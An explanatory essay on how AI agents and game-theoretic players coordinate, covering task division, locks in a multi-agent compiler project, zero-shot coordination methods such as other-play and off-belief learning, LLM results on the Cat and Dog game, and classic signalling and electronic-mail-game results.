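A habit that leads agents to make the same choice hurts them when they have to divide tasks. If four agents each pick one of four tasks at random, they cover all the tasks in 4! = 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations, or 9.4% of the time. For *n* agents and *n* tasks, the probability is *n*!/*nⁿ*.

| Agents and tasks | Chance of covering every task | Average share of tasks left undone |
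|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 35% |

Spare options help. Four agents choosing among 100 tasks all choose different ones 94% of the time.

Copies of one model can do much worse at dividing tasks than agents that choose uniformly at random. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, proved that agents choosing independently with the same probabilities are most likely to all choose differently when every option is equally likely, so any shared favourite lowers their chance. If each of four agents picks one task 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they cover all four tasks with probability 24 × 0.7 × 0.1³ = 1.7%, and if they always pick the favourite, they never do.

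Anthropic observed several shared favourites among agents in its August 2026 experiments, including the branch name "mvp-game-loop". If thirty agents chose at random from a million names, the chance of any two picking the same one would be only about 0.04%. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another but still duplicated projects and ran into similar failures.

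In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This is a less pure case of coordination, since each agent was trying to get its own jobs through. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on practices, but notes that this depends on how readily the model collaborates.

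### Names, turns, delays and locks

Identical agents that never act at random can't separate on their own if they start in the same state and see the same things. They take the same action, which leaves them in the same state again. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) illustrates this with two identical robots that stand between charging bays and always head for the same one. Something has to break the symmetry by giving the agents a reason to act differently.

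The simplest remedy is to give each agent a name. Yuan and colleagues gave two agents running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ten steps to collect eight items. At each step, both agents chose an item simultaneously, without exchanging messages, and if they chose the same one, neither got it. The agents were instructed to work out whether the items had to be divided and to base the division on their roles. The table shows how often they collected all eight items, depending on what distinguished the agents and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

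| What distinguished the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The names "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| The names "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% |

Raising the temperature was a poor substitute for a name, but random choice can still work. The agents needed only four successful steps to collect the eight items, so they could fail six times and still finish in time. Two programs that picked among the remaining items with equal odds would have done so in about 98% of runs. A model at temperature 1 still picks some items more often than others, so if a design depends on random choice, ordinary software should make the choice.

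Agents that use names to divide items also need a rule for which name gets which items. Yuan and colleagues tested agents called Leader and Follower with an ordinary prompt at temperature 0 in one scenario, and the agents never finished because neither name implied which items belonged to whom. The successful prompt told agents to put the items in a standard order before dividing them. Yuan and colleagues say the agents derived the division themselves, but the designers had supplied much of the convention.

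Asking agents to predict each other worked less well. They collected everything 73% of the time, and when they had to choose differently, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time. If each expects the other to take the first item, both move to the second and collide.

Seeing a list in the same order helps two agents choose the same item but makes it harder for them to choose different ones. When they had to choose different items, showing them the list in opposite orders raised success with an ordinary prompt from 41% to 95%, because each started at a different end. The same change cut success at choosing the same item from 97% to zero.

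Agents can also take turns choosing. If they can see earlier choices, nobody needs to pick a task that is already taken, but the last agent has to wait for all the others. A random delay gives agents an order without anyone assigning it. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which neighbours on a ring try to have different colours, includes a comparison program whose agents each change colour with probability 0.3 per step. If two clashing neighbours both always changed, they would clash forever. With a probability of 0.3, exactly one of them changes in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of steps, which ends their clash.

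A lock is a shared record that accepts only one claim to each task. If two agents try to claim the same task, the second finds out before doing any work that the task is taken. Agents can therefore avoid duplicating work without having different preferences or accurately predicting what others will do.

### Sixteen agents building a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a large project that relied on locks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. No agent was in charge, and the agents had no separate channel for messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code and usually picked the problem that seemed the most obvious next step. Because the agents were copies of one model, they were likely to pick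 the same problem.

An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task in a shared folder. Git, the software that kept the shared copy of the code, let only one agent claim each task, so a second agent had to choose a different one. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted the task's text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

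This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling different small programs. They got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

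Locks can keep agents from working on the same task, but they can't create separate tasks. Carlini created them using GCC, an established compiler that was known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in the files given to the agents' compiler. If it failed, the agent could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

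Because the selections were random, different agents encountered different bugs. Suppose ten files each trigger a bug and each agent's compiler handles a random tenth of the kernel. An agent then encounters one of these bugs on average, and two agents have only about a 10% chance of sharing any. Carlini used the same idea in the quick version of the ordinary tests. Each agent ran a different random sample of the tests, but its own sample stayed the same, so it could tell whether its changes had broken anything.

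He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. After two weeks and almost $20,000 in computing costs, the team had 100,000 lines of code that could compile a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, with some help from GCC on one of them. There was no comparison team without locks or random selections, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the same agents had been stuck on the kernel until the random selections were introduced, which is good evidence that the selections helped. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required further tests on combinations of files.

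## Coordinating with an independently developed partner

Agents that interact for long enough can settle on a convention, and a designer who controls a whole team can give its members names or locks. Neither method is available when an agent first meets one built by another developer, as when two companies' self-driving cars reach a narrow passage from opposite ends. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for cooperation at a first meeting without prior agreement on the task.

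### Why self-play produces private conventions

The usual way to train a team by reinforcement learning is self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself or with a fixed partner. In two-player zero-sum games, this also prepares the agent for unfamiliar opponents, but in common-interest games two optimal strategies can be incompatible. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that must swerve to avoid each other. If both happen to favour the right early in training, swerving right earns more reward, and further training strengthens the habit. Another run may end with both swerving left. Robots from separate runs therefore crash half the time, even though each robot always avoids the partner it trained with.

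Researchers detect such habits with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents trained by the same method should be about equally skilled, so if they score much lower with each other than with the partners they trained with, the difference is mostly due to incompatible conventions.

Agents can score far worse with independently trained partners than with their own in Hanabi, a card game whose players can't see their own cards. The players work together to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. A player can spend one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents with a leading self-play method. These agents averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other training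 runs. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card".

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with unfamiliar partners. One agent that Hu and colleagues tested scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, but 9.15 with people. An agent can also have no gap because it plays equally badly with everyone, so both scores matter.

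### Other-play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues asked which training method independent designers should agree on if they can't agree on how to play any particular game. They illustrated the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no labels that both players can see.

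Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, since the tenth pays only 0.9. Agents from separate runs therefore pick the same lever only a ninth of the time, for an average score of 0.11. If both had pulled the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time. It is the only lever that two strangers can both identify from the payoffs alone, whereas most focal points depend on labels or shared culture.

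Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, finds the tenth lever by training each agent with partners that may have relabelled the game. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged. Here, the nine equal levers can trade places, but the tenth must stay where it is. Self-play maximizes *J*(π₁, π₂), the team's average score when the agents follow policies π₁ and π₂, whereas other-play maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

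Suppose each agent pulls the tenth lever with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the nine. Since the relabelling scrambles the nine, the team's average score is

0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

The expected payoff is 0.11 at *q* = 0 and peaks at 0.9 at *q* = 1. The tenth lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. An agent trained to do its best with a mixture of self-play agents would pull one of the other nine levers at random, because none of those partners ever pulls the tenth.

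In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each agent during training. They also tried training agents to predict which of their cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

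The prediction task alone helped more than other-play alone, so broken symmetries weren't the only obstacle. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club scored an average of 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Pairs lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on breaking them. One other-play agent learned the rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which other-play doesn't remove because shuffling the colours leaves the rule unchanged. The choice between colours and numbers for telling a partner to play a card is also arbitrary. When Hu and colleagues returned to Hanabi in 2021, their other-play agents consistently used numbers, and they averaged only 4.05 points with an agent that the researchers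 had steered toward using colours.

Treutlein and colleagues found that other-play itself can have several incompatible best solutions. In the repeated matching game, for example, "stay after a match" and "switch after a match" work equally well if both players follow the same rule. Swapping the names of the options doesn't turn one rule into the other, so other-play rates them equally, and separate runs may learn different rules. They proved that adding a shared tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without a shared arbitrary rule. They suggested instead letting designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds.

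### Off-belief learning

An agent that sees its partner act must decide what to infer about things it can't see. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a training method that controls this inference. If a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the card is certainly green. It is also playable if the players have a convention of hinting only at playable cards, but a stranger may not follow that convention.

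Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy, usually one that acts at random. The agent interprets all past actions as if this policy had produced them, but assumes that everyone will play well from now on. A random player's hints carry no hidden meaning, so the agent relies only on the facts they state. It can still choose hints that give its partner useful facts, because it expects the partner to act on them sensibly.

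This gives the level 1 policy. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so if its partner passes up a move that looks good, it infers that the partner knows of a reason against it. Each higher level does the same with the level below it. Hu and colleagues proved that each starting policy leads to exactly one result, so separate runs from the same starting policy should in principle produce the same policy.

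| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an imitator of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 in Hanabi without any conventions. The next three levels add about three points, nearly all of which remain in cross-play.

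The proof covers only turn-based games. If Ann and Bob choose left or right at the same time, there are no past actions to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. A designer can make the game turn-based by deciding who moves first, but the partner's designer needs to pick the same order. The method also needs a simulator that can replay imagined situations. Because agents interpret past actions through a fixed policy, they can't form a new convention with a partner during a game.

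### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues tested off-belief learning on a game in which one player can send an ambiguous signal for free or give up points to send a clear one. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal odds, behind a wall that blocks Bob's view. She can give up 5 points to remove the wall, turn on a light on Bob's side for free, leave the light off, or end the game. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. They share the score.

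| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

Leaving the light off is also a signal if "on" stands for one animal and "off" for the other. But "on" could mean cat or dog, and neither meaning is better. If Alice and Bob use the same convention with probability *p*, signalling followed by a guess earns on average

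10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

This beats the certain 5 from removing the wall only if *p* is above 0.75. Strangers with no reason to expect either convention have *p* = 0.5 and average zero. Bob's threshold is lower because removing the wall is no longer possible once Alice has used the light. He can only guess or decline, and guessing beats the 0.5 for declining if *p* is above 0.525. If *p* is between 0.525 and 0.75, Bob does better on average by guessing, even though Alice should have removed the wall.

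Self-play agents learned to use the light, and they scored 10 with about half of the agents from other runs and −10 with the rest. Level-1 off-belief agents always removed the wall. Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so he would decline to guess if she used it. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall. An ordinary level-1 reasoner assumes that its partner acts at random in the future as well as the past. It ends the game for 1 point, because a random Bob might guess wrongly even with the wall gone.

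### Language models with opposite "natural" conventions

Language models can read a description of a game and play it without training. They might therefore recognize that a convention is arbitrary, or all have learned the same one. To find out, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested models on nine small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026). In some tests the model chose each action during play. In others it wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt, and the researchers paired one model's program with another's. They told the models about cross-play and instructed them to aim for a high score in it.

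In one round of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then decided that "on" usually corresponds to the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the "natural convention", since a light is an active warning, and guessed wrong. Gemini had considered removing the wall but decided that 10 points were worth the risk of leaving it up.

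Some models had no convention. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Pairs of Grok agents averaged −0.75, and 53% of their games failed, about what random guessing would produce. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5%, but it then turned the light on for both animals. It seems to have assumed that a copy would share its convention, even though it didn't have one.

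The programs had clearer conventions, but these differed from program to program. Some put the words in alphabetical order, so that cat went with off and dog with on, or the reverse if the program listed "on" before "off". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1. The programs averaged 9.75 in self-play and −0.51 when paired with another model's program. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*) in German.

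Names sometimes helped programs coordinate. In a game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8 points, programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all matched the letters and numbers in order. In a similar game where only the reverse code could earn the full 10 points, some programs still followed the order, and the average across models was 6.48. Shared associations are useful when programs have no other basis for agreement, but in the second game, following them meant missing the full payoff.

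### The effect of more reasoning

More reasoning made some models better at Cat and Dog and others worse. Pairs of GPT-5 mini agents averaged 3.23 with low reasoning effort and 0.86 with high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to hallucinate a shared convention. For three newer models, they measured how often Alice removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
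|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Claude Opus 5 improved greatly with more effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved, and it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed it. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicts how it handles an ambiguous signal.

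### A shared text of coordination principles

Other-play assumes that designers agree on a training method. Hayler and colleagues proposed an equivalent for language models, called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that every developer puts in its agent's prompt. Their version, which doesn't mention any particular game, is an instruction to avoid any action that relies on a signal with an equally good alternative meaning, or on roles that could just as well be reversed.

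With this text, four models from different developers scored exactly 5 in every pairing in Cat and Dog, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models worked examples from other games was much less reliable. Programs from different models improved from −0.51 to 4.46. The next table gives results for agents that chose each action and played with a copy of themselves. Hayler and colleagues counted a game as a failure if it scored at or below a set threshold.

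| Game | Model | Score without text | Score with text | Failures without text | Failures with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 | 8.22 | 23% | 5% |
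| Tiny Hanabi | GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 10% | 18% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

The text reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. But in the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, this counts as an improvement only because the threshold is 49.5, just below the 50 points that agents get by spending points to be certain in every round. A better plan, which the text discouraged, is to risk a guess in the first round and use the result to establish a convention. Two strangers average 0 in that round, and if Bob then adopts Alice's meaning, they earn 10 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 90.

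In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, with a penalty of 1,000 points. With the text, Grok's average rose, but more games failed because each agent waited for the other to go first. The agents needed an arbitrary order for crossing, but the text included a warning against arbitrary roles.

Hayler and colleagues also had a model search for a better text, using programs that Grok 4.1 Fast wrote for two of the games. The text it found was about a third as long as the researchers' own and advised agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. It outperformed the researchers' text for Grok agents that chose each action. Either text would be most useful if everyone adopted it, but in Cat and Dog only Alice needs to, because once she removes the wall, Bob can see the animal whether or not he has read the principles.

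### Coding agents that test their policies

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 30 November 2026), by some of the same researchers, reached a much more favourable result. Newer models had two hours to write a policy as code, test it in self-play, and revise it. They could run games but couldn't see the simulator's code, use the internet, or test their policy against another run's. Their instructions were to do well with independently written partners. The finished programs then played without further help from the model.

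One test was Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which only some players can see which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the "demonstration" kitchens, the informed cook can start the dish and let the partner copy it. The "grounded" kitchens have a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks have to work out what signals mean as they play. The table compares cross-play scores.

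| Kitchen | Self-play training | Best other method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

Agents trained by self-play had scored between 145 and 195 with their own training partners in these kitchens, so almost all of their success depended on private conventions. Programs written by different models also worked well together, and pairs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 programs scored highest.

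The test-time scores are the most striking, because off-belief learning and the coordination principles both discourage agents from forming conventions during play. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs placed markers on a counter and recorded which ingredient the partner cooked after each one. It reused markers that produced the right dish and tried others when the partner did nothing. If the partner started to interpret a marker differently, the program discarded what it had learned and started over. If a marker changed after cooking had started, the program for the cook's role treated the change as a correction.

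Yokai is a cooperative memory game with face-down cards. With nine cards and perfect memory, the best earlier method averaged 4.8 in cross-play, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. With imperfect memory, earlier methods scored close to zero, while these two models scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in 25 games.

### Hanabi with human conventions

Serious Hanabi players often agree on conventions beforehand, so Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written guide to a popular set called H-group. They tested the resulting programs with Will-Hanabi, a community-made program that follows the guide, and with bots trained on records of human games. The last two methods in the table used the guide.

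| Method | Cross-play | With Will-Hanabi | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.97 | 21.75 |

The method in the top row had the highest cross-play score and almost no gap from self-play (24.48), yet it did worst with both outside partners. Agents from separate runs can all learn the same conventions even if no other partner uses them. Claude Fable 5.1 with the guide came close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. The guide slightly lowered its score with the bots trained on human games, perhaps because many of the players in those games used other conventions.

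The coding agents' programs still performed much worse than specialized agents in ordinary cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that code is a clumsy way to track beliefs over a long game. Their hybrid method trains a neural network by self-play and rewards it for agreeing with the program's choices. The network starts from the program's written conventions and learns the finer details from experience.

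In the wide test-time kitchen, Claude Opus 5 scored 209 in self-play but only 120 in cross-play, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 4 in cross-play. No people took part, so the results with bots are only indirect evidence about human partners. The models may also have known about the games from their training data. Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any and did about as well. In two new kitchens, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play training, so memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation.

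### Why the two studies disagree

Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to newer models and to repeated testing. They partly separated the two effects by comparing programs that a model wrote in one attempt with those it submitted after testing and revision. The table gives cross-play scores.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one attempt | GPT-5.6 Luna, revised | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | GPT-6 Astra, revised |
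|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration kitchen, simple | 56 | 85 | 151 | 191 |
| Test-time kitchen, wide | 14 | 4 | 185 | 177 |
| Hanabi | 7.0 | 13.2 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Revision improved on the single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models. But the choice of model mattered more than testing. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts were far better than GPT-5.6 Luna's revised programs and beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten environments.

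A better model can't be the whole explanation, however, because both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. When it chose each action in Cat and Dog, it gave up reward for certainty in at most 11% of cases. When it wrote a program for the simple grounded kitchen in a single attempt, it scored 130 in both self-play and cross-play, with no sign of a private convention. Writing a policy in advance may lead a model to consider both roles. But Hayler and colleagues found that, with older models, programs relied more on arbitrary conventions than agents that chose each action did.

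Hanabi results don't settle the matter either. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models choose each action. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with 19 to 21 for the best programs in the later study by Chirra and colleagues. But Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues used older models and let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, whereas the later study gave such teams zero. Mixed teams scored between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored with copies of itself, so the researchers didn't see the collapse typical of self-play training.

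The instructions also differed. When Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that would work with strangers and supplied no guide to conventions, they told the coding agents not to assume shared roles or signals and to avoid "a private convention" that works only with a copy of the same program. This advice closely resembles the coordination principles that Hayler and colleagues tested as a separate treatment, which raised scores in Cat and Dog on their own. The single-attempt programs received the same advice, so that comparison can't measure how much the advice contributed.

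The games also differ in that a cook who misreads a signal can learn from the failed delivery and try again, while Bob gets only one guess. Neither study kept the model, game and instructions the same and varied only whether the model chose each action or wrote a policy. An inexpensive first step would be to run the newer coding agents on the one-round Cat and Dog game, with and without the warning about private conventions.

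## Communicating when no one has a reason to lie

In the Cat and Dog game, Alice gains nothing by misleading Bob, but her light helps him only if both give it the same meaning. Messages between agents with a shared goal can also get lost, and two agents that both write in English can still read the same message differently.

### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis also used *Convention* to explain how signals acquire meaning. In the simplest signalling game, a sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends one of two signals, red or blue. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses between two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. The table gives their average payoff for every pair of sender and receiver rules.

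| Sender's rule | Red: act 1, blue: act 2 | Red: act 2, blue: act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1: red, state 2: blue** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **State 1: blue, state 2: red** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always red** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Always blue** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the sixteen pairs are perfect codes, and two fail every time because the players use opposite codes. Ignoring the signals is also an equilibrium. If the receiver always chooses act 1, no signal changes the outcome, so the sender loses nothing by always sending red. If the sender always sends red, the receiver learns nothing and can't do better than 1/2. Choosing between the two perfect codes is a pure coordination problem, while choosing between a perfect code and no communication is more like Hi-Lo.

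When the states are equally likely, players can easily escape the equilibrium in which they don't communicate. If the sender happens to send blue slightly more often in state 2, the receiver does better by listening, and the sender then has a reason to use the code consistently. Signals that warn of rare events are harder to establish by trial and error. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who always chooses act 1 is already right that often, and should choose act 2 after seeing blue only if the sender sends blue more than nine times as often in state 2 as in state 1.

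### What cheap talk can achieve

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that such messages can still be believable. Listeners act on what they believe, so a speaker who shares the listener's interests would hurt herself by lying.

In the main example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer thinks the two are equally likely. They both want her to have a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If she tells the truth and the employer believes her, she always gets the right job. If the employer ignores her, it always offers the undemanding job, which is right half the time. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in Lewis's game, and so is using a code in which "swordfish" means high ability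 and "sauerkraut" means low.

Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd that people who share a language would ignore each other when no one has a reason to lie. People start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. On this view, a listener may disbelieve a message but will still understand it. Economists call this the rich-language assumption.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed communication by a speaker with a limited reason to exaggerate. Suppose Sally's ability lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and she wants the employer to overestimate it by *b*. If *b* is 0.1, she can credibly say only whether her ability is below or above 0.3. The employer then estimates it at 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like to pass for 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Below 0.3 she prefers the lower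 estimate, and above 0.3 the higher one, so she has no reason to lie. If *b* is 0.25 or more, nothing she says is credible. If *b* is zero, she can credibly state her exact ability. In Lewis's game *b* is zero, so incentives don't limit how much the players can communicate.

People also use cheap talk to announce what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin imagine Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. The station may be the focal point, but Susan can say, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Roberto can trust this for two reasons. Susan wants him to believe it only if it is true, and if she thinks he believes it, she has a reason to go there. In the Stag Hunt, only the second reason applies to a promise to hunt the stag.

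Talking doesn't help immediately if both players speak at once and name different restaurants. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side. Players in a pure coordination game can solve the problem by talking long enough, but they solve it sooner if they know who speaks first.

### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the coordinated attack problem to examine what happens when messages can get lost. Two generals camp on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

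General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A must confirm it, and so on. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, such as "A knows that B knows", but common knowledge requires all levels.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed one after a certain number of deliveries, and take the plan that needs the fewest. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if it didn't arrive. A plan with one delivery fewer would therefore also work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needs the fewest. A plan with no deliveries fails too, because B never learns of the attack.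 *Common knowledge revisited* shows more generally that when delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it.

The generals demand certainty, but Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a similar breakdown can occur when players only want to do well on average. Suppose Ann learns each evening whether the cinema has a good film, which it does 49% of the time, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. When there is a good film, Ann and Bob each gain 1 if both go. Anyone who goes alone loses 2, and staying at home is worth 0. When there is no good film, both should stay at home. If there is a good film, Ann's computer automatically sends Bob's a message. The computers then confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

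If Bob receives nothing, he is 99% sure that there is no film, so he stays at home. If Ann's computer sends a message and gets no reply, either the message got lost (1%) or Bob's confirmation did (0.99 × 1% = 0.99%). The chance that Bob heard nothing is therefore 0.01/0.0199, or slightly over 50%. Ann's expected payoff from going to the cinema is at best 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51, so she also stays at home. Bob faces the same odds if his confirmation gets no reply, and the same argument applies at every later step. Ann and Bob therefore never go, even though their computers exchange about 100 messages on an average film night.

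### How much agreement is enough

Ann and Bob would do much better without the confirmations. If Ann goes whenever there is a film and Bob goes whenever he receives her message, they meet on 99% of film nights and each averages nearly 1. Ann is willing to go because, with no reply to wait for, she is 99% sure that her message arrived. The automatic confirmations ruin this plan because a missing reply makes her doubt that the message arrived.

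De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, describes Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's version, in which people choose whether to send messages and each message slightly reduces the sender's payoff. One message, or one message and one confirmation, can then be enough for them to coordinate. People can still get stuck expecting long chains of confirmations, but de Jaegher found that these chains are unstable if a player can also send a message without having received one. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that the breakdown in Rubinstein's version persists with more realistic timing and in some groups of more than two players.

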